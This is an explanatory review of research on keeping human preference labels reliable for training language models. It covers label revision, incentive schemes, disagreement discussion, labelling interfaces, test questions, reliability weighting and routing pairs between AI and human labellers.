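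Relabelling a comparison days later makes it harder for people to repeat their first choice from memory, but the new label isn't necessarily better. In the chatbot-memory study, people who repeated comparisons after three days chose the same answer 68% of the time. Suppose the right answer for each pair is the one the person usually prefers, and that people make mistakes independently and at the same rate on both occasions. Then 68% consistency implies 80% accuracy each time, so replacing the first labels with the second wouldn't improve accuracy.

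Keeping both labels would help. On these assumptions, matching labels are right 94% of the time, and where the two differ, each is equally likely to be right. Asking for a third label on the 32% of pairs where they differ would raise overall accuracy to about 90%. This wouldn't correct a labeller's lasting habit, such as favouring long answers.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) found more encouraging results from a second pass. Between 10 and 15 non-experts worked on each of three tasks, with about five people per item. In the second pass, people saw an earlier answer and its explanation, and either kept the answer or changed it. The table shows average individual performance, with agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa.

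| Task | First pass | Second pass | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate how positive a film review is, from 1 to 10 | Squared error 2.43 | Squared error 2.00 | 0.819 → 0.892 |
| Match an explanation to an answer in mathematics | 83.0% right | 88.0% right | 0.685 → 0.731 |
| Answer questions about the timing of events | 38.2% right | 40.0% right | 0.529 → 0.560 |

To gain five points on the mathematics task, people must have corrected at least 29% of the wrong answers. If they also changed 2% of the right answers to wrong ones, they must have corrected 39%.

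This doesn't show that looking at one's own answer again is enough to improve it. Some people saw their own earlier answer and others saw someone else's, and the main results don't separate the two cases. The instructions always described the earlier answer as another labeller's and asked people to agree or disagree with it. Someone inclined to give a film review a 6 may settle on 7 after seeing another labeller's 8. Averaging of this kind usually reduces error and raises agreement even if nobody finds a mistake.

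Practice could also explain some of the gains, because no comparison group repeated the tasks without seeing an earlier answer. Tao and colleagues tested statistical significance only for language models, and the 1.8-point gain on the 250-question timing task could be chance.

The wording of the request may matter too. Five language models that followed the same instructions all rated film reviews less accurately on the second pass. When the researchers told the models to change a rating only if they found a specific error, the models changed far fewer ratings and their accuracy fell less. The researchers didn't test this wording with people, but asking labellers to name the error before changing a label might also prevent needless changes.

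### Seeing someone else's answer

In a second experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues, 191 people matched paintings to four famous artists. Their initial accuracy was about 36%, compared with 25% for guessing. On the second look, half of them saw the correct answer and half saw a random one. Seeing the correct answer raised accuracy, while seeing a random one made no significant difference.

Random hints did no measurable harm, but this is only mildly reassuring. People may soon have noticed that the hints were worthless, and they had so few right answers to begin with that accuracy had little room to fall. A reward model's wrong suggestions are usually more plausible than random hints, and people in the earlier experiments often followed plausible suggestions without checking them enough.

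Better labels after a hint don't prove that revision was worthwhile, because the developer could have used the hint as the label. In the painting experiment, copying every correct hint would have given 100% accuracy, and Kobayashi and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have done this. Revision adds something only if labellers can spot errors in the hint as well as use the hint to spot their own. Tao and colleagues found some evidence that they can. When people revised answers from language models, they made at least as many improvements as harmful changes in nearly every case, even on film reviews, where the models were initially more accurate than the people.

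Showing labellers other people's reasons may work better than showing only those people's choices. Kobayashi and colleagues mention two earlier systems, Revolt and MicroTalk, that let people change their answers after reading others' justifications. In preference labelling, a reason such as "answer A has the wrong date" gives the labeller a claim to look up, which "B is better" does not.

Good hints may also teach people to label better. In the bird experiment, people who had seen accurate answers did better on a later test without hints than those who hadn't. The painting experiment showed only a slight learning effect, with no significant difference between correct and random hints. A follow-up study, *Empirical Study on Effects of Self-Correction in Crowdsourced Microtasks* (Kobayashi, Morita and colleagues, 2021), found that the learning didn't carry over to similar tasks. A labeller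 who learns from corrections on summaries may therefore need new training when the prompts change to coding or medical advice.

### Paying people to revise honestly

If pay depends only on the final label, a labeller who will be shown a reference answer can guess at first and then copy it. *No Oops, You Won't Do It Again* (Shah and Zhou, 2016) proposes a payment rule to prevent this. Labellers answer a set of questions, see a possibly wrong reference answer, and may change their own. Their pay depends on both their first and final answers to some gold questions hidden in the set. Anyone who answers at random and then copies the reference answer earns nothing.

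Shah and Zhou's rule can't guarantee an honest first answer from every labeller. According to the referees' summaries on the review page for *No Oops, You Won't Do It Again* at ICML, a machine learning conference, they proved that no rule of this kind can encourage perfect honesty in both stages. Their rule guarantees an honest first answer only when the labeller's confidence is far enough above 50%, so the guarantee may fail when the labeller finds two options almost equally good.

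Shah and Zhou simulated workers labelling data, and in some simulations five workers who corrected themselves produced better training data than nine who didn't. One referee objected that the simulations assumed a lower error rate after the second look and never used the payment rule. Kobayashi and colleagues tested revision with real people, whom they paid a flat fee of about $1, and accuracy rose. An elaborate payment rule may therefore not be necessary, although a flat fee doesn't stop people from copying.

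In *Millionaire* (2018), a related payment scheme, people can skip the hint when they feel confident. This keeps their confident labels independent, but someone who is confident in a wrong answer never sees the hint that might correct them.

Shah and Zhou's rule requires gold questions, which have known correct answers, but most preference comparisons have no such answer. Paying labellers for matching the majority instead would encourage them to abandon sound judgements that most other labellers don't share.

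### Discussing disagreements

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, measured how much discussion raises agreement. Two of the researchers independently judged whether 222 texts were factually consistent with their sources. These were difficult cases, in which language models had disagreed with the dataset's original label. After the two researchers discussed the cases they had disagreed on, their agreement rose from 75.7% to 93.2%, and kappa from 0.486 to 0.851.

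When the researchers changed a label during their discussions, they changed it from "consistent" to "inconsistent" 69.3% of the time. Nahum and colleagues explain that one researcher had found an inconsistency the other had missed. This makes sense, because it is easier to point out a false statement than to show that there isn't one. The same imbalance could arise if the researchers had become too strict during the discussions, and the study can't rule this out because their joint decisions became the gold labels.

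Labellers can agree more often without becoming more accurate. Suppose two labellers are each right on 70% of pairs and make independent mistakes. They are both right on 49% of pairs, both wrong on 9%, and disagree on 42%.

| How they settle disagreements | Agreement after discussion | Accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| The right labeller wins 80% of the time | 100% | 83% |
| The right labeller wins half the time | 100% | 70% |
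| The right labeller wins 30% of the time | 100% | 62% |

If one labeller is more senior or more confident, the other could lose most of their arguments even when right. Discussion also doesn't help when both labellers have made the same mistake, because they don't disagree.

Non-experts can share many such mistakes. Nahum and colleagues also had crowdworkers with minimal screening label 400 texts, three people per text. Of the texts that all three called consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original labels and the gold labels. Reviewing only disagreements would have missed all of these errors.

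Discussion suits pairs of responses where one labeller may have missed a checkable fault. When two labellers simply prefer different tones, asking them to agree replaces two honest labels with a compromise. Recording their independent choices before the discussion would preserve both original labels and show how much they disagreed.

### Would labellers notice a mistake on a review screen?

Wu tested this indirectly with preference comparisons from Anthropic's dataset. Fifty people from the recruitment site Prolific each compared 20 pairs of answers. After half of these choices, a page showed a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. On four of the ten pages, the answer shown was the one they had rejected.

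In 182 of the 200 swapped cases (91%), the participant gave a reason without pointing out the swap, and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. One participant had chosen an explanation of how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. They then praised the answer they had rejected, which mistakenly called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

But people who didn't object hadn't necessarily changed their minds. Of the 182 reasons, 69 described the answer the person had chosen, 42 described the one swapped in, and 71 were too vague to classify. Many people may have written from memory without reading the page closely. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so some had noticed it and said nothing.

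A labeller's written reason doesn't confirm the label. Someone who clicks the wrong answer and then sees only that answer on the next page may well justify it instead of correcting it. Wu also cites experiments in which people who accepted a false report of their choice later chose in line with that report. Showing an earlier label, especially a mistaken one, could therefore influence the review.

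The experiment doesn't show that labellers miss their own mistakes when they look for them. The page hid the other answer, so participants couldn't compare the two, though Wu notes that professional labelling software often keeps both on the screen. The page also asked participants to explain their choice, not to check it. They had no chance to choose again, so we can't calculate how many labels a review would have corrected or made wrong. A fairer test would show both answers in a new order, hide the earlier choice, ask the labeller to choose again and compare both choices with a gold label.

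### Editing the chosen answer

When Meta collected preference data for Llama 3, labellers could improve the answer they had chosen by rewriting it themselves or by telling the model what to change. Some of the data therefore contained three ranked answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

Editing can fix a fault that both original answers share, which choosing between them can't do. It may also make it easier for the reward model to learn the reason for a preference. If the labeller changes only a wrong date, the edited and original answers differ in accuracy and almost nothing else, so length or tone can't account for the preference.

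Ranking every edited answer above the original is risky because some edits make the answer worse. A non-expert who shares a common misconception may "correct" a true statement, and the false version will then be ranked first even though nobody has compared the two. Non-experts are less likely to introduce errors when they edit for clarity or tone. A developer could check the edits by asking a second labeller to compare the two versions without knowing which one was edited. Iterative label refinement includes a similar comparison, but a model writes the alternative answers.

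Requiring an edit could also discourage labellers from reporting faults, as having to type corrections seems to have done in the emissions experiment. Letting them mark a fault without fixing it would avoid this.

### Revising labels from earlier rounds

A developer may want to revise old labels because its instructions have changed, for example to put truthfulness before helpfulness. Some of the old labels will then be wrong by the new standard, even though the labellers did what the developer asked. Relabelling these pairs makes the old data match the new instructions.

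Relabelling makes labels worse if the labellers' criteria have drifted while the instructions stayed the same. Suppose labellers were right on 80% of pairs in the first round, but have since come to favour a confident tone and are now right on 70%. If they relabel 10,000 old pairs, the number of correct labels falls from 8,000 to 7,000. The old and new data will look more consistent because they share the same bias. If the developer overwrites the original labels, it also loses evidence of the drift.

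A developer can test whether revision improves labels on a sample before relabelling everything. Researchers or experts would judge the pairs whose labels changed, using the current instructions and without knowing which label was new. If they agree with the new label on clearly more than half of these pairs, relabelling probably helps. Strength ratings need a separate check, because labellers' expectations may have risen even where their choices haven't changed.

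Language models can help find the labels that most need review. Nahum and colleagues found that when models were more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, experts agreed in over two-thirds of cases. Flipping the labels that the models confidently rejected improved a classifier trained on the data, while flipping random labels did not.

*RLTHF* (2025) reports a similar experiment on preference labels. The researchers trained one reward model on all the human labels in Anthropic's conversation dataset and another on all those in OpenAI's summary dataset. They flipped every label that didn't match the reward model's prediction, which was 25% of the first set and 20% of the second. Policies trained on the revised datasets improved more than policies trained on the originals. The researchers concluded that flipping had corrected more errors than it introduced, but the new labels may also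 have been easier to learn from because they were more consistent.

Automatic flipping can also erase real differences of opinion. If a reward model flips every minority label on a pair, the labellers appear to agree unanimously, and the next reward model may score the two answers too far apart.

Over many rounds, a developer that lets its latest reward model flip old labels may remove the labels that contradict that model's mistakes. It would be safer to keep the original labels and have a person judge the disputed pairs again without seeing the old label or the model's prediction.

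## What other measures keep labels reliable over many rounds?

Besides letting labellers revise their work, a developer can redesign the comparison, check and pay labellers differently, give some people's choices more weight, or leave the easier pairs to an AI system. These measures solve different problems. For example, a bonus may persuade a careless labeller to read both answers, but it won't help someone who is already careful notice a false claim about tax law.

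### Splitting answers into claims

To compare two long answers, a labeller has to remember both while looking for differences. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that helps with this. GPT-4 splits each answer into short claims, keeping the original words as far as possible. A second model scores each claim's relevance to the user's question, and the interface shows less relevant claims in paler text. Lines connect similar claims in the two answers, making it easier to see what only one mentions. Labellers can still read the full answers.

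The researchers tested the interface on 160 people from Prolific, who each made five comparisons with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. The pairs came from Anthropic's public dataset, and a choice counted as accurate if it matched the dataset's label. Accuracy was 66.3% with DxHF and 61.6% without it, a statistically significant difference. Among the 138 people who reported less than full certainty, the gain was 6.4 percentage points. Comparisons took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF.

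These gold labels are weak because they record the choices of Anthropic's labellers, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with those labellers only about 63% of the time. DxHF may have moved people towards the typical labeller's choice rather than the better answer. Shi and colleagues observe that people's choices moved closer to the consensus.

If the gain is real, DxHF is worth the extra 18 seconds per label. When labellers make mistakes independently, the majority vote of three people who are each 61.6% accurate is right 67% of the time, about as often as one person using DxHF. The researchers excluded anyone who answered in under ten seconds, and by that standard the two extra labels would take at least 20 seconds.

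It is less clear which feature helps. In a second test, 36 people scored 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the connecting lines and 63% without the shading. Each version had only 108 comparisons, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

The main test used only ten pairs of answers. None required professional knowledge, and the two answers in each pair were similar in length, so the test is weak evidence about specialised subjects or labellers who favour longer answers. We also don't know whether the gain would last over months of work. Shi and colleagues don't recommend the interface for judging tone or coherence, and one participant warned that people might stop reading the answers as a whole.

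The shading can also make every labeller miss the same error. If the relevance model fades the sentence that contains a dangerous drug dose, all of them become less likely to read it. DxHF is best suited to hurried reading and to answers that are hard to compare. It can make a false claim easier to find and look up, but a non-expert still has to suspect that the claim is false.

### Changing how labellers answer

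A new interface can lower agreement, at least at first. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) gave a new tool to six in-house labellers at Google who had been judging summaries for at least six months. The tool made the text easier to read and let them highlight every occurrence of a word in the article and its summaries. Average agreement (kappa) fell from 0.59 to 0.46, then rose to 0.52 over the last 100 items.

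Unfamiliarity probably explains part of the fall. But the researchers had also changed the task from picking the best of five summaries to ranking as many of the top ones as the labeller wished, and they used a new set of 500 articles, so we can't tell how much the interface contributed. A developer who makes such a change between rounds could mistake its effect for labeller drift. Giving the new interface to a random half of the labellers first would avoid this.

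All six labellers said the highlighting was useful, although one never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that people whose jobs depend on a company may feel they have to praise its tools. How often the labellers changed their top choice before submitting was more informative than their opinions, because it was significantly related to how far they agreed with each other. A developer could record these changes and ask for a second label wherever the first labeller made one.

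Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether people choose between answers more reliably than they rate them, using 33 people on a graduate computer science course and 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset. The students rated each answer from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the two answers and said how much better their choice was. Choosing showed no advantage, with a weighted kappa (a measure of agreement) of 0.43, compared with 0.48 for the ratings.

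However, the two formats often produced different labels. When the researchers converted each person's ratings into choices, the converted choices matched that person's direct choices on 60% of pairs, counting "no preference" as a third option. Two different people who both chose directly agreed on 59%. Nobody repeated the same format, so some of the mismatch may be ordinary inconsistency. The instructions also didn't define "quality", so people could judge by one criterion when rating and another when choosing. A developer who switches formats between rounds therefore can't treat the old and new labels as one series.

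Rankings are another option. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) recounts that InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons, but they aren't independent. If a labeller mistakenly ranks the worst answer first, eight of the comparisons are wrong.

When two answers are close in quality, labellers might need a scale that lets them express doubt. In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, Du (2025) had labellers set two sliders for each answer, one for support and one for opposition. The remainder out of 100% counts as hesitation. Someone who sees equal strengths and faults might set both sliders to 40%, leaving 20% hesitation, while someone who has little idea might choose 30% and 20%, leaving 50%. The lowest rating on Meta's scale for Llama 2 couldn't distinguish between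 these two cases.

Du compared the sliders with two simpler formats.

| | Two-way choice | Five-point scale | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between labellers | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Agreement with own labels a week later | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Time per comparison | 45 seconds | 53 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Loss of quality per hour | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The last row suggests that sliders reduce fatigue, but each format had only five labellers, all of them professionals. One person who tired quickly could account for much of the difference. Du doesn't explain how the study scored quality over time or test whether the differences are significant. Surprisingly, people also set four sliders faster than they made one choice, which may mean that those in the slider group were faster workers.

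The agreement figures may not be comparable either. For the sliders, Du defines agreement by the distance between people's settings. Suppose one labeller gives an answer 50% support and 30% opposition, and another gives it the reverse. They lean in opposite directions, yet the published formula gives their agreement as 0.9. The results justify a larger trial with non-experts, but they don't show that sliders keep labellers from tiring.

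### Test questions

None of these formats shows a developer who is working carefully. One common check is to hide questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. If a labeller attends to a share $\eta$ of the pairs, gets every easy question right when attending and otherwise guesses, their expected score on easy test questions is

$$\eta + \frac{1-\eta}{2} = \frac{1+\eta}{2}$$

A score of 90% therefore suggests that the labeller attended to 80% of the pairs.

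Few preference comparisons have an answer that everyone accepts, so an annotator who chooses the less popular one is often not being careless. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, conclude that a question used to test annotators needs a clear answer and must look like an ordinary comparison. They choose candidates from the pairs on which a reward model is most confident. On most of the six datasets they examined, the most confident tenth of one model's predictions matched the existing labels more than 90% of the time.

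In a trial of the method, 90 people from Prolific each picked the safer answer in seven ordinary pairs and two test pairs. Half of them saw disguised test pairs, and the other half saw the same pairs with a sentence telling them which answer to select. Everyone could earn a bonus by getting both test pairs right. With disguised test pairs, people who passed were right on 92.2% of the ordinary pairs, and those who failed were right on 81.1%. With the open instruction, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%.

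The disguised questions thus separated the two groups by 11 points instead of seven, though the researchers report no significance test. The ordinary pairs also had fairly clear answers, so we don't know from this study how well these people would have judged close pairs. And because everyone could earn the bonus, we can't tell whether it made anyone more careful.

Two questions are also too few to judge an individual, since someone guessing at random will pass both a quarter of the time. With ten questions, that chance drops to 0.1%. But if the developer requires a perfect score, it will also fail 18% of labellers who get 98% of such questions right.

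Test questions become less useful over many rounds. Labellers may recognise them or share the answers, which is one reason Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend a pool of a few dozen to a hundred. As the policy improves, an old pair with a crude fault will also start to stand out from the other pairs. The developer then needs new test pairs from the current policy. If it uses its latest reward model to choose them, labellers can lose money for correctly rejecting that model's confident mistakes. The researchers also mention having experts check each new batch, which would prevent this.

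### Repeated comparisons and pay

A developer can instead have an expert inspect a sample of each person's labels. In their work on test-retest monitoring, Liu and colleagues calculate that the expert would need to inspect roughly 100 to 500 comparisons per labeller on three of the four datasets they examined, even with an ideal test. Most pairs in those datasets were close, so careful and careless people produced similar labels. For someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week, weekly checks of that size would be hard to afford.

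Their alternative is to repeat some comparisons without telling the labeller. The expected share of matching labels is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

where $\eta$ is again the share of pairs that get the labeller's attention, and $\delta$ measures how inconsistent people are when they do pay attention. At $\delta = 0$, attentive people always repeat their choice.

The weakness is that the developer has to know $\delta$. The participants in the chatbot-memory study repeated 68% of their choices. If attentive people always repeated their choices, the participants would have attended to only 36% of the pairs. If attentive people repeat their choices just 75% of the time ($\delta = 0.5$), the participants attended to 72%. A developer could estimate $\delta$ from a small group working under close supervision, but would have to re-estimate it as answers get closer in quality and attentive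 people become less consistent.

The number of repeats needed is manageable. If attentive people make the same choice on 90% of repeated pairs, someone who pays attention to only 80% of pairs will make the same choice on 82%. About 130 repeats would detect that difference four times out of five. Swapping the order of the answers the second time also exposes anyone who always picks the left-hand one.

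Developers can tie pay to either kind of check. Both papers model a labeller who weighs effort against money. A bonus for reaching a pass mark rewards extra care mainly near that mark, so a labeller who expects to pass comfortably has a reason to take less care. Pay that rises with every correct or matching answer keeps rewarding care. Liu and colleagues measure the developer's loss relative to an ideal in which the developer can see effort directly. They find that this loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ with a bonus and $1/n$ with proportional pay, where $n$ is the number of checks. Going from 100 to 400 checks would leave about 44% of the loss with a bonus and 25% with proportional pay.

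These formulas describe how fast the loss shrinks but not how large it is, so a developer can't use them to work out which scheme is better with 50 checks. Real labellers may also be less calculating than those in the model. In the image-labelling experiment by Hata and colleagues, raising the pass mark made no significant difference to accuracy.

Test questions and repeated items mainly address carelessness. Neither rewards a labeller for noticing a subtle error that the developer hasn't already found, and paying for consistency fully rewards a labeller who makes the same mistake every time.

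### Giving reliable labellers more weight

When several people label each pair, a developer can estimate how reliable they are without gold labels. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, adapt a method that statisticians have used since the 1970s. In outline, it works like this:

1. The developer starts with a rough estimate of each labeller's reliability, for example from how often they agree with the majority.
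2. For every pair, it calculates how probable it is that each answer is the better one, counting reliable labellers' choices more heavily.
3. It uses those probabilities to estimate each labeller's reliability again.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

Take a pair on which one labeller prefers answer A and two prefer answer B. If the first is right 90% of the time and the others 60%, and neither answer is more likely to be better beforehand, the probability that A is better is

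$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4}{0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6} = 0.8$$

The reliable labeller's answer outweighs the other two. In the third step, the first labeller is credited with 0.8 of a correct answer for this pair, and the others with 0.2 each. Huang and colleagues' version also records the kinds of mistakes each person makes, so it can detect someone who calls too many pairs a tie.

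The labels then train the policy with different weights. Let $s$ be 1 when everyone with a preference agrees and 0 when their reliability-weighted votes split evenly. The weight of a pair is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\tanh\frac{s}{\lambda} + 1\right)$$

where $\lambda$ controls how sharply the weight rises with agreement. Even an evenly split pair gets a weight of 0.5, at least half that of a unanimous one, so the method plays down disputed pairs without discarding them. Huang and colleagues report better results than with standard training methods.

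Most RLHF data has only one label per pair, so the method can't compare different people's labels for the same pair. The developer could estimate reliability by having five people label the same tenth of the pairs, which would require 40% more labels overall.

Reliability can also change between rounds, so the developer should update the weights as new labels arrive. They can simply rerun the estimation after each round and discount older labels. If a labeller matched the inferred answers on 90 of 100 pairs in the first round and 70 of 100 in the second, counting both rounds equally puts their reliability at 80%, while giving the first round half weight puts it at 77%. A steeper discount detects drift sooner but makes the estimate noisier. If every labeller's match rate falls by a similar amount, the more likely cause is that the answers have become harder to tell apart.

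Liu and colleagues also cite an online scheme by Hao and Duan for cases where labellers misreport their preferences to sway the result. It is designed to identify the most accurate labeller over repeated interactions.

### When most labellers share an error

Reliability weighting fails when most labellers make the same mistake, because it then treats the mistake as the correct label. For example, five labellers might each be 85% accurate on ordinary pairs, which make up 80% of the data. In the other 20%, the worse answer contains a convincing falsehood. Four labellers always fall for it, and the fifth, who knows the subject, never does.

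| | True accuracy | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four who miss the falsehood | 68% | About 88% |
| The one who spots it | 88% | About 68% |

The method wrongly estimates that the four are more accurate than the fifth person, who is actually the best labeller. This happens because it treats the four's answer as correct on each of those pairs and marks the fifth person wrong. When it next calculates the probabilities, it assigns more than 99.9% to the false answers. It also gives the fifth person less influence on the ordinary pairs.

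Adding more labellers of the same kind would only strengthen the error. A developer needs outside information, such as expert-checked labels on some of the pairs with hidden falsehoods. Estimating each labeller's reliability separately for each subject would also help, so that a chemist's vote counts for more on chemistry but not on poetry.

Huang and colleagues assume that every pair of replies has one true preference, although they describe it as a statistical summary rather than an objectively correct answer. A labeller with unusual but stable tastes will therefore also look unreliable, such as someone who consistently prefers brief replies in a group that likes long ones.

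### Sending people only some of the pairs

If an AI system can label most pairs well, people can judge just the rest, and *RLTHF* proposes a way to find those pairs. A language model first labels every pair, and the developer trains a reward model on those labels. When the reward model's scores fit a label poorly, the label is probably wrong, so a person judges that pair. The developer adds the human corrections, retrains the reward model and repeats the process. On Anthropic's conversations and OpenAI's summaries, *RLTHF* reports matching full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human effort.

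Savings on that scale could pay for experts. If people label 7% of the pairs, experts who earn twice as much per hour and take twice as long would cost 28% of what non-experts would have cost for the whole set, before the cost of the AI labels. Routing pairs to experts is therefore a promising way to reduce errors that non-experts can't see. But if the developer keeps the same non-experts, routing may increase those errors, because the pairs an AI system gets wrong are often hard for people too.

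Routing also tends to miss the AI labeller's consistent errors. Suppose the AI mislabels 20% of pairs, half through random slips and half because it favours longer answers. The reward model learns the preference for length, so its scores agree with those labels and it doesn't flag them. Even if people correct every slip, 10% of the labels remain wrong, all in favour of the longer answer. To find such a pattern, the developer also has to send experts some randomly chosen pairs without showing them the AI's choices.

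Replacing people entirely would remove that check. Wu also tested fifteen AI judges in *Aligning to Illusions*, and the results suggest that such judges may not be a safe substitute. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that the language models they tested tended to agree with each other more than the human labellers did. However, the models' preferences correlated only moderately with people's, and they agreed poorly with people about how much better one answer was than another. A panel of AI judges may therefore look reliable because its members share the same habits.

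An AI labeller that works well in the first round may also miss more errors as the policy improves, as the automated checker in *Checking the Checkers* did. A developer that relies on AI labels should therefore have people check a new random sample in every round.
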